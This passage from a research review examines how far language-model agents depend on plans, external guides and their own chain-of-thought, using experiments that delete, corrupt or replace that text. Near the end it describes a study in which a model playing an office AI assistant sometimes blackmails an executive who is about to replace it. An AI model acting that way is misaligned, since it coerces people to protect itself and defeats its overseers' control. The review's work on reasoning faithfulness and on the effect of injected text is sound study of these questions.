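The table lists the main shapes a degradation curve can take. Most fit more than one explanation, and random variation in the choice of names or in training could distort any of them.

| Shape of the curve | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| Flat | The agent ignores its subgoals. It repairs them before the measurement. The new names carry the same information as the old ones. The errors only add steps that the agent can skip. |
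| Straight line down to zero | The agent depends fully on one name per task. |
| Steep fall, then a long tail near zero, as in SCOPE | The agent depends fully on several names per task, or partly on a larger number. Any remapping at all damages training. The draw at the lowest rate happened to include common items. |
| Fall that levels off at the success rate without subgoals | The agent falls back on other information when its subgoals fail. Some tasks need no subgoals, and the agent fails the others. |
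| Fall to below the success rate without subgoals | The agent follows wrong subgoals and wastes its steps. Training rewarded it for the wrong behaviour. It has no other source for the final goal. |
| Flat at first, then a sudden fall | The agent can repair or work around a few errors but not many. The draw at the higher rate was the first to include a common item. |
| Fall, then a recovery at high rates | The agent needs consistent plans more than correct ones, as with the maze models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on partly shuffled traces. The draws at the higher rates were lucky. |

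## Do language-model agents act on the plans in their context?

SCOPE's employee learns what to make only from its manager's subgoals, so it can't overrule them. A language-model agent can ignore its plan and work from the task and its latest observations instead. Compliance is how closely the agent's actions match the plan, and a record of the run is enough to measure it. Reliance is how much the agent's actions or success would change if the plan changed, so measuring it requires an intervention. An agent can comply fully with a plan without relying on it, like a commuter whose satnav suggests the route she already drives every day.

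### Scoring a programming agent against its plan

*Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026; also appeared as *From Plan to Action*) measured how closely agents followed a plan, then changed the plan. The agents used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. Four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) each tried to fix 500 real software bugs under eight plan settings, for 16,000 runs. Runs on another 31 bugs from a harder set brought the total to 16,991.

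The standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates to the relevant code, reproduces the bug with a new test, patches the code and validates the patch. Liu and colleagues sorted each agent's actions into phases automatically. If $\Phi$ is the set of phases in the plan and $A$ the set of phases in the run, their scores are

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap A|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad POC = \frac{L}{|\Phi|}, \qquad PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup A|}$$

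$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

PPC falls when the agent skips a phase, and PPF falls when it adds one. POC measures order using $L$, the largest number of phases that first appear in the run in the same order as in the plan. PC combines all three.

In one failed run, the agent spent its first four steps on tests, before looking at the code. It covered all four phases, but only three were in order, so POC was 0.75. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was 0.91. In another failed run, the agent went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it. Skipping half the plan gives PPC and POC of 0.5 each but an overall score of 0.63, so an agent can depart far from its plan and still get a respectable score.

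Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely on bugs they solved than on bugs they didn't. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and GPT-5 mini complied slightly less on the bugs it solved. GPT-5 mini often skips the reproduction phase on easy bugs and follows the plan more closely on hard ones, which it is more likely to fail. Its lower compliance on solved bugs therefore doesn't show whether the plan helps.

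### Taking the plan away

In one setting, Liu and colleagues deleted the plan and left only a general instruction to fix the issue. The success rate fell for every model, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Behaviour with the standard plan | Behaviour without a plan | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Follows all four phases in order, and adds others | Mostly the same | Minor |
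| GPT-5 mini | Often skips reproduction, and adds other phases | Mostly the same | Minor |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Adds almost nothing, but skips or reorders phases | Mostly navigation, then the patch | Substantial |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Complies least of the four | Mostly navigation, then the patch | Largest |

Devstral-small complies closely with the plan but hardly relies on it, because it learned much the same workflow in training. DeepSeek-R1 complies least, yet its performance drops most when the plan is removed. Ranking the models by compliance to predict which ones need the plan would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

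Liu and colleagues suggest that even a plan the agent follows badly can keep its reasoning on course, and that without one the DeepSeek models settle on a patch too early. There may be less of a puzzle here than it seems. DeepSeek-R1 follows the plan badly compared with Devstral-small, but it does even less of the plan's work when nobody asks for it. If the plan gets it to test its patches in some runs, that could be enough to raise its success. The plan's effect on behaviour is therefore a difference between two scores, both measured against the standard plan:

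$$\text{effect on behaviour} = PC_{\text{with plan}} - PC_{\text{without plan}}$$

An agent can have a high first score and a difference near zero.

### Bugs that agents fixed only without the plan

Every model also fixed some bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with the plan. Many of these fixes were due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, GPT-5 mini's result varied on 99 of the 500 bugs, and DeepSeek-R1's on 213. The last column counts only bugs on which all three runs had the same result.

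| Model | Fixed only without the plan | Left after excluding unstable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 |

That leaves 31 of the original 96, and chance may explain some of those too. An agent with a one-in-four chance of fixing a bug will fail three times and then succeed on the fourth about 10% of the time.

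Liu and colleagues found that in these cases the model commonly followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug first, but wrote an incorrect test. It then kept changing its patch but could not pass the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the right patch. The researchers find this alarming because a model that can fix a bug without reproducing it may have seen the fix in training.

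DeepSeek-V3 fixed 191 bugs with the standard plan and fewer without it. It fixed 23 bugs only without the plan, so it must have fixed at least 24 only with it, about an eighth of its 191 successes. Chance inflates both counts.

### Plans with a phase missing, added or moved

Leaving one phase out of the plan gives the clearest evidence that the plan affects behaviour. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only reproduction. The agents seem to have taken the omission as a reason to skip the phase. Their success fell notably with that plan, and GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, which it uses to catch its bad patches.

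Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, much as SCOPE did worse with wrong subgoals than with none. For DeepSeek-R1, though, a good part of the harm had little to do with software repair. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format on 349 bugs, which led to repeated errors and ended the run early. The same thing happened on 413 bugs when Liu and colleagues added a last phase for summarizing the changes. An agent can evidently fail after an edit to its plan that doesn't matter to the task. These failures also lower the compliance score, because a run that ends early doesn't reach the later phases.

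Adding useful steps to the plan didn't reliably help either. Starting the plan with an instruction to run the project's existing tests lowered DeepSeek-V3's success rate, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from finding the bug.

In another setting, the plan put the patch before reproduction. Devstral-small mostly ignored this change. Its order score on solved bugs was 0.75, exactly what an agent gets if it keeps to the old order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, but it also does that without a plan, so this is weak evidence that it followed the new order. It fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, and its success rate on the bugs with stable results changed little, from 38.3% to 38%.

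Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all the models, but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think that reminders stop agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. The phase scores would not reflect this improvement, because an agent searching the wrong directory still counts as navigating. Repeating the task description instead of the plan would test whether the plan's content matters or any timely reminder would work as well.

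### Does the plan still affect the model one action later?

Success rates can't show when a plan stops mattering during a run. Mehta and Datta looked for that point inside the model. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-only household where a typical task is to heat some food and put it away. They prompted the agent for a step-by-step plan before its second action and kept the request and reply in its context.

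The researchers then replayed each run with that exchange deleted and everything else unchanged, including the agent's later thoughts and actions. Before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its context at a given layer of the network. They compared the states with the plan ($h_A$) and without it ($h_B$):

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

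A contrast of 0 means the two states point in the same direction. Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero, as it should be. In Llama-3.1-70B, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, across 80 tasks and 15 layers. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta warn against concluding that the model forgets its plan after one action. The two contexts differ in length, in the position of every later word and in the structure of the conversation, as well as in the plan. At the first action, the plan exchange is the most recent exchange in one context and missing from the other. By the second, both contexts contain the same new action and observation. The contrast between them might fall just as quickly if the deleted exchange had been unrelated to the task.

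The replay can also put part of the plan back into the context it was removed from. After the first action, that context contains a thought that the agent wrote while it could see the plan, and the thought may mention heating the apple and then taking it to the table. The two hidden states could then become more alike because the agent is carrying out its plan rather than forgetting it.

Models that write long reasoning before each action make this worse because they restate the plan as they go. Deleting the reasoning from only one of the two contexts doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried it, the contexts already differed before the plan, with a contrast of 0.0199 at one layer. In an exploratory test on 15 tasks, Qwen3-32B, which reasons in this way, had a contrast that grew over the run to about 0.13, the reverse of the Llama pattern.

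In 31 runs, another language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. In 74% of these runs, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure. This drop may help predict departures, or the contrast may shrink over time in most runs, in which case it would fall below 0.05 before many late departures anyway.

Mehta and Datta ran the model without the plan only to get its hidden state, and they discarded the action it produced. Comparing that action with the original one would have measured reliance on the plan more directly, because the size of the difference between hidden states might not indicate whether the action changed.

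### Keeping the plan but losing the history

Mehta and Datta also tested agents that actually lose part of their context. Long-running agents often have to delete old messages to make room for new ones. They ran Llama-3.1-70B five times on each of 30 tasks under each of several deletion policies, for 150 runs per policy. The compressed contexts kept the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the four latest messages, with or without the plan.

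| Rest of the history | Plan kept | Plan deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Deleted except for the latest messages | 20.7% | 22.0% |

Deleting the history greatly lowered the success rate, and keeping the plan did not reduce the loss. The gap between 20.7% and 22.0% is two runs out of 150. A third policy, which added reminders of the plan when triggered by a measurement of the model's hidden state, reached 24.7%.

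These results show that the plan alone can't replace the history, but not whether the agent needs the plan, because no agent in the experiment loses only the plan. Deleting the history also removes the agent's record of where it has looked and what it has picked up, so the fall from 56.7% to 22.0% can't be attributed to the plan. If an agent with a full history but no plan also scored about 57%, the plan would add little to success. If it scored 40%, the plan would matter, but only in combination with the observations the agent uses to track its progress.

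In a separate test on 30 tasks, re-inserting the plan throughout the run changed the number of tasks the household agents solved by at most one. Reminders did help the programming agents, but those agents received a proven workflow written by people. The household agents received their own earlier guesses about where things might be, which later observations could make obsolete.

### Plans that agents write and then leave

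Oota and colleagues studied how often agents follow their own plans. They gave three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) tasks from ALFWorld, SWE-bench (software repair), and Mind2Web and WebArena (both web tasks). In one condition, the agent acted one step at a time. In another, it first wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it worked in the same way. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

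In WebArena, 42% to 68% of runs passed this check, compared with 12% to 45% elsewhere, depending on the model and the tasks. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 39% of those with four or five, and 10% of those with eight to ten.

A constant success rate per step would produce most of that decline. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time will complete a four-step plan 41% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. In ALFWorld, however, Gemma-4-26B followed half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, which is too steep a drop for a constant rate to explain.

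The check is rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. People may reasonably disagree about whether an agent followed a plan to fetch a mug from the cupboard if it looked there but found the mug on the desk.

We need the success rates to judge whether the plans helped. The table shows them for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The fifth column covers runs in which a separate program made the agent carry out a plan fixed in advance. The last column gives the success rate for the best of four such programs.

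| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan | Success with no plan | Plan in context | Fixed plan enforced | Best enforced method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% |

Putting a plan in the context made little difference to average success. Across all three models and four sets of tasks, the change ranged from −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points, with six rises and six falls. Some runs may still have needed their plans, since gains on some tasks could cancel losses on others. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability of necessity (that a successful run needed its plan) between 0.08 and 1.

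Oota and colleagues emphasise the last column, which they take as evidence that agents gain most when a program enforces their plans. But much of the rise to 91.8% on ALFWorld may come from extra attempts, because the method writes several plans, tries each one and picks the best result. Another of their methods reached 96.3% when they simply retried it three times.

The column for a fixed, enforced plan comes closer to isolating the effect of compliance, although the agent wrote a new plan for that condition. Enforcement raised success in ALFWorld but lowered it by ten points in WebArena, where the agent had followed its plans most often without enforcement. When an agent departs from its plan, it may be correcting a mistake in the plan.

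If agents relied heavily on their plans, they should also succeed more often with better plans. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. Among agents with a plan in context, the grades were almost unrelated to success. This is only weak evidence against reliance, because average grades were around 2.8, which leaves little room for plans to differ.

### Guides that contain information the agent lacks

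Agents do rely on their context when it contains a guide from someone else, which can include facts they have no quick way to discover. By contrast, an agent writes its own plan from a task description it can still read.

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called MIRAGE, in which the goal is always clear and achievable but the guidance may be wrong. In its navigation tasks, the agent crosses a village map of 12 by 12 squares and sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. In its dungeon game, the agent must collect materials, craft the right weapon and defeat a boss. The table shows success rates (%) with a correct guide, a guide containing false details, and no guide.

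| Model | Navigation: correct | False details | No guide | Game: correct | False details | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85 | 72 | 30 | 70 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 19 | 32 | 46 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 58 | 24 | 10 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 38 | 12 | 1 | 44 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 58 | 31 | 32 | 69 | 26 | 8 |

These agents lost between 26 and 61 percentage points when a correct guide was removed, far more than Oota and colleagues' agents lost without their own plans. For GPT-4.1 mini in navigation, the probability of necessity is between 0.65 and 0.82.

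A guide with false details still beat no guide in seven of the ten comparisons, so SCOPE's finding that wrong instructions do worse than none doesn't always hold. One reason is that these guides are only partly wrong. A dungeon guide with an invalid weapon recipe can still help the agent in other ways.

In one set of web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 87% of the time with full guidance, 37% with some steps missing and 11% without guidance. But when Fu and colleagues removed half of the steps in a separate test on the same site, the agent sometimes did worse than with no guidance. Like the programming agents whose plan omitted reproduction, it may have treated an incomplete list as complete.

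The agents sometimes follow a guide despite plain evidence against it. In one cooking task, the agent followed the guide to the farm for corn, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent then found corn in the store, reasoned that it shouldn't buy any because the guide specified the farm, and went back to cook without it.

An agent that follows every instruction in a false navigation guide can still succeed, because some of the guides only add a detour. GPT-4.1 mini could therefore have reached its 72% success rate either by spotting errors or by taking detours without noticing. Its following rate, which is how often it takes the detour, would distinguish the two.

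Fu and colleagues also tried warning the agent that its guidance might be flawed and giving it an example of how to recover. The warning raised success from 48% to 60% in cooking tasks where stored ingredients had gone missing. But it lowered success from 65% to 58% when the cooking guide was correct, and from 46% to 43% when a navigation guide described its landmarks correctly. When the navigation guide gave wrong distances, success fell from 22% to 16%. The warning seems to have made the agent less likely to follow guides in general, without making it much better at telling which ones were wrong.

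## What happens when the reasoning text is replaced just before the action?

Fu and colleagues altered guides that came from outside the agent. An experimenter can also replace the reasoning that a language model itself writes just before it answers or acts, and see what the model does next. Unlike SCOPE's remapping, this replacement happens at run time, so any effect comes from how the trained model responds to the text.

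### Mistakes, cuts and filler

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported influential early tests of this kind. A model with 175 billion parameters wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The researchers altered this reasoning before the model picked an answer.

In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked the model for its answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and had the model rewrite everything after it. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

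The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning text or added a mistake to it.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
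| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers, so reasoning can affect a model's answers even when it barely improves accuracy.

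On all eight tasks, adding mistakes to the reasoning changed more answers than cutting it did, perhaps because the mistakes misled the model. But some of these answers would have changed even without a mistake, because the model rewrote the remaining sentences.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more time to compute. The dots never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on some tasks, perhaps because the model had seen nothing like them in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." in a later version of this test, because Zaman and Srivastava had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

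### Models that notice the mistake

Many models are now trained specifically to reason at length, and they often catch errors in their own text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine such models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine had solved. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia at five points in the reasoning, and had the model continue eight times from each edit.

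The models still reached the right answer at least five times out of eight on nearly every problem. After a paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it. Sentences expressing doubt became much more common just after an edit, then returned to their usual rate of about 15% within five sentences.

Like a flat degradation curve, an unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model ignored the text or that it repaired the error. The length of the reasoning helps to distinguish the two. In seven of the nine models, a wrong step or a false fact made the reasoning about 9% to 22% longer, which suggests that these models did not ignore it.

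Of the edits von Recum and colleagues tested, having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far did the most damage, even though it kept the content. Accuracy fell more consistently than it did after edits that introduced errors. The paraphrases contained about half the usual amount of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference to their older model, which wrote only a few sentences and had less need to check itself.

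The same ambiguity affects *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), which tested an agent based on GPT-4o. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first reasoning step, and the agent then rewrote all the later steps and the answer. Another language model judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of maths questions. In one case, the reversed first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost exactly its original answer.

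Khanzadeh concludes that much of this reasoning is "Reasoning Theater", which has no influence on the answer. But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to what it already knew. The experiment let the agent rewrite those later steps, so its answer may have depended on them even though it didn't depend on the first one.

The figures also call for some caution. The study describes 500 queries, but its overall rate of 0.767 comes from 30 reasoning traces, which are too few to produce the separate rates of 92%, 96% and 20%.

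### Forcing the action at once

An experimenter can prevent this kind of recovery by requiring the agent to act immediately after the edit. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. Before each step, it saw the whole map as text, reasoned about it and chose to move left, right, up or down.

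Suppose the agent had gone up on one map and right on another. The researchers showed it the map where it had gone up, followed by the start of its reasoning from the map where it had gone right. They then added a phrase that forced it to answer, and measured the probability it gave each move. They did this for 396 mismatched pairs, using about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

When borrowed reasoning replaced the agent's own just before the action, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much text was replaced. The agent's original move on this map got only 0.13 to 0.17. Explicitly telling the agent to ignore the mismatched reasoning barely helped, changing the move in 5.8% of cases and producing the intended move in only 1.0%.

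The map still had some influence. With 90% of the reasoning in place, the agent's top choice was the reasoning's move 98.5% of the time when the map matched and 68.9% when it didn't.

The result for the shortest passages is surprisingly strong. In ordinary runs, the agent gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning, yet with a tenth of the reasoning from a different map, it gave the borrowed move a probability of about 0.6. The mix of moves in the pairs may partly explain this. Before any reasoning, the agent already gave "right" a probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended with that move, compared with 0.14 for "up" and "down" in decisions that ended with those moves. If "right" was often the borrowed move, its probability would have been high even without the borrowed text.

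Okcu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a single sentence. They stopped the agent at 240 points in its reasoning and added "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is", followed by the agent's second choice at that point. The table covers the 201 cases in which this second choice differed from the move the agent had eventually made.

| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the sentence | Share that switched to the suggested move |
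|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the switches didn't come merely from adding text. But the neutral sentence named no move, so this control doesn't show whether the agent accepted the suggestion as a conclusion or just copied the last direction it read. Li Auto's driving model might also have copied the inverted directions it was given.

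The agent also had to make these choices in the middle of its reasoning. When uninterrupted, it changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through. It might have rejected many of the suggestions if it had been able to keep reasoning.

### Conclusions carry more weight than facts

Another experiment, in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), separates the plan in a passage of reasoning from the facts that support it. The agent deals with log files that may be locked. The researchers built pairs of histories that differ in whether a file is locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. The agent's move matched the reasoning it received.

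They then changed only the statements about the lock in the reasoning. A readout of the lock's state shifted to match, but the agent's move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have acted on the unchanged plan and conclusion, regardless of the edited statements about the file.

An experimenter who corrupts the wrong part of a plan could therefore miss an agent's strong dependence on the plan. For example, "There are no birch planks in the inventory, so the next step is to craft six" contains a fact and an instruction. If the experimenter changes the item name only in the fact, the agent may still craft the planks. SCOPE's subgoals contain no such supporting text, so every changed name changes what the employee has to reach.

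The same study shows why an agent might rely on reasoning. In some histories, the file's lock changed once after the opening statement. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B behaved as if it had used the outdated opening statement: in 17 pairs it moved the file that was now locked, and in 4 it moved the one that was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Working out the current state in writing seems to have given this small model information it couldn't reliably produce in a single step.

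### Editing the network instead of the text

If text controls the action so strongly, it might be possible to find the decision inside the network and change it there. Okcu and colleagues tried this on the activations, the network's internal numbers, for the last 12 or so tokens of reasoning. They could predict quite well from these activations how firmly the agent had settled on one of the four moves.

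Changing the activations did much less than changing the text. When the researchers added a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with values from another decision never produced the intended move, but replacing all of them across the whole stretch of about 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer.

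Editing the reasoning text is more thorough than editing activations. Replacing the activations at one layer for 12 tokens leaves hundreds of earlier tokens of reasoning in the context, and the agent can still get its original conclusion from them. Swapping in reasoning from another map replaces all of that text. A sentence suggesting a new move also leaves the earlier text in place, but it states the move in plain words that every layer of the network processes.

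Okcu and colleagues note that they had no direction in the activations that was already known to steer this model, so they could not check whether their method would have worked with a good one. Their failed edits show only that a researcher can predict something from activations without being able to control it through them. The activations may still play a part in the decision.

### A wrong argument for the wrong action

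Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, compared missing reasoning with wrong reasoning in the same trained model, which Lu and colleagues did not do for SCOPE. They trained Qwen3-8B in the text-only household ALFWorld to choose between an expert's action and a different one that the model had proposed before this training. The model reasoned in its own words and earned its main reward for picking the expert's action, so nothing rewarded the reasoning itself, as was also true of the maze models trained on shuffled traces.

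The researchers tested the original and the trained model on 400 new pairs of actions. Each model answered in three ways: with its own reasoning, with no reasoning, and after a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The researchers inserted this argument as though the model had just written it, and the model only had to complete its choice.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
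|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Accuracy with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Accuracy with a wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the wrong argument favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Removing the reasoning did not hurt the original model's performance, but replacing it with a wrong argument made the model fail almost every time. Li Auto's driving model showed a similar pattern.

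The trained model benefited somewhat from reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered its accuracy by 5.75 percentage points, and substituting the wrong argument lowered it by another 30. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, between 7% and 22% of the model's correct choices would have been wrong if its reasoning had been removed, and between 41% and 57% would have been wrong if its reasoning had been replaced with the wrong argument.

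The following rate in the last row also needs a baseline, because the original model had proposed the worse action itself and might often have picked it without any argument. When it gave no reasoning, it missed the expert's action 53.75% of the time, so it chose the worse action at most that often. The argument therefore raised the rate of that choice by at least 28 percentage points. The same calculation for the trained model gives a rise of at least 9 points.

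With the wrong argument in place, the trained model chose the expert's action in 50.75% of cases and the action the argument favoured in 28.25%. The remaining 21% of answers matched neither, so part of the lost accuracy may come from confusion rather than from following the argument.

Liu, Liu and colleagues present the lower following rate as a benefit of training the model to judge actions. The model may have learned to question an argument that doesn't fit the situation. But it was also far better at recognising the right action without any reasoning, which could also explain the lower rate. Okcu and colleagues found that an inserted sentence has less effect on a model that already strongly prefers another move. Comparing the two models on pairs where they were equally confident would show whether the training did more than strengthen the model's preference for the right action.

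### Any subgoal, or the right one?

Wrong text can do better than none, as with some of Fu and colleagues' false guides. *Subgoal-swap results* (2026), an August entry in a developer's research log, gives a clear example. It describes a test of a robot policy, a model that predicts a robot's next movements. The policy accepts a short text describing the current subgoal. The developer replaced this text with a subgoal from the same relative point, such as halfway through, in another episode from the same dataset.

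The developer measured the error in the policy's movements on recorded episodes. With no subgoal, the average error was 5.80. Subgoals from other episodes cut it by 0.113, and the true subgoals cut it by 0.290.

Comparing the three conditions separates two benefits. Presence is what the policy gains from having some plausible text in the place where a subgoal belongs, and content is what it gains from having the right text:

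$$\text{presence} = E_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{swapped}} = 0.113$$

$$\text{content} = E_{\text{swapped}} - E_{\text{true}} = 0.166$$

Here $E$ is the error in each condition. The two benefits add up to 0.279 instead of 0.290, a gap too small to affect the argument. According to the log, roughly 40% of the benefit comes from the presence of subgoals and 60% from their content. An experimenter who had only removed the subgoals would have attributed all of the benefit to their content.

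The developer also checked the swapping code by replacing each episode's text with the same text. The results exactly matched the earlier run with true subgoals, so the code changed nothing but the text. A similar check would have helped rule out a bug in SCOPE's renaming code.

The estimate of presence is probably too high, because some of the swapped subgoals weren't wrong. Short labels recur across episodes, and 8.4% of the swaps happened to match the true label word for word. If those frames gained the usual 0.290, the others gained only

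$$\frac{0.113 - 0.084 \times 0.290}{0.916} \approx 0.097$$

which lowers the presence share from about 39% to 33%. Others may have been right in substance. An instruction to reach towards the object, for example, suits many episodes.

The pattern over time fits this explanation. If the mere presence of text reduced the error, the developer expected the reduction to be about the same for near and distant movements. Instead, swapped subgoals cut the error by 0.041 for the first ten predicted movements and by 0.175 for the last ten. The reduction from true subgoals grew similarly, from 0.081 to 0.480. Either partly correct text helps more with distant movements, or any text at all keeps the policy's predictions from drifting. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

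The effect of having a subgoal present may also reflect the harm of leaving the space blank. This could happen if a missing subgoal was as unfamiliar to this policy as an empty plan was to Lee, Kim and colleagues' robot model.

This robot policy did better with wrong subgoals than with none, whereas SCOPE did worse. Both comparisons measure only the net effect, which is the benefit of having any subgoal minus the harm from its being wrong. A wrong subgoal may mislead the robot policy on some frames and still lower its average error because plausible text helps on the others. For SCOPE, the harm outweighed any benefit. SCOPE's item names were also drawn at random, while the robot's subgoals at least came from the right dataset and the right stage of an episode.

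True subgoals reduced the robot policy's prediction error by only about 5%, and the developer did not test whether the robot completed more tasks. When the policy wrote its own subgoals, the error fell by 0.018, and running the policy took about three times as much computation. Human-supplied labels from the wrong episode helped more than the subgoals the policy wrote itself.

### Handwritten and resampled text

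Inserted text can distort a result if the model would never have written it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call such an edit "off-policy", and call an edit "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have produced it from the text so far. They make on-policy edits by resampling, which means having the model generate many possible next sentences and choosing one with the intended meaning, such as doubt.

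The researchers tried both kinds of edit in a fictional office. The model plays an AI assistant that reads the company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it. Sometimes the model decides to blackmail him. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics, and let the model continue.

Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, and neither did sentences from another model or from a different run of the same model. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tested only handwritten doubts might have concluded that doubt doesn't influence this decision.

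The model's immediate reactions differed less. The table shows how it responded in the text right after each insertion, and includes a separate test on maths problems.

| Task | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Maths | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
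| Maths | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones, at least briefly. Their effect must have mostly disappeared as the model continued writing. Macar and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text triggers the model's tendency to correct errors.

The resampled sentences may also have been more specific than the handwritten ones. One resampled example, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the idea before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. The first is a better objection as well as a more natural one, so its success doesn't depend only on whether the model would have written it.

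In maths, handwritten sentences provoked a reaction more often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues think a correction in maths depends less on its context. So handwritten edits don't always make reasoning look less important than it is.

Okcu and colleagues' handwritten sentence worked very well, probably because it named a specific move and the agent had to act before it could reconsider. The doubts in the office scenario were vague, and the model could reconsider them before acting. The same edit could make reasoning look decisive if the agent acts immediately, and irrelevant if the model keeps writing first. Both results would be correct, but the agent normally works as in the second case.

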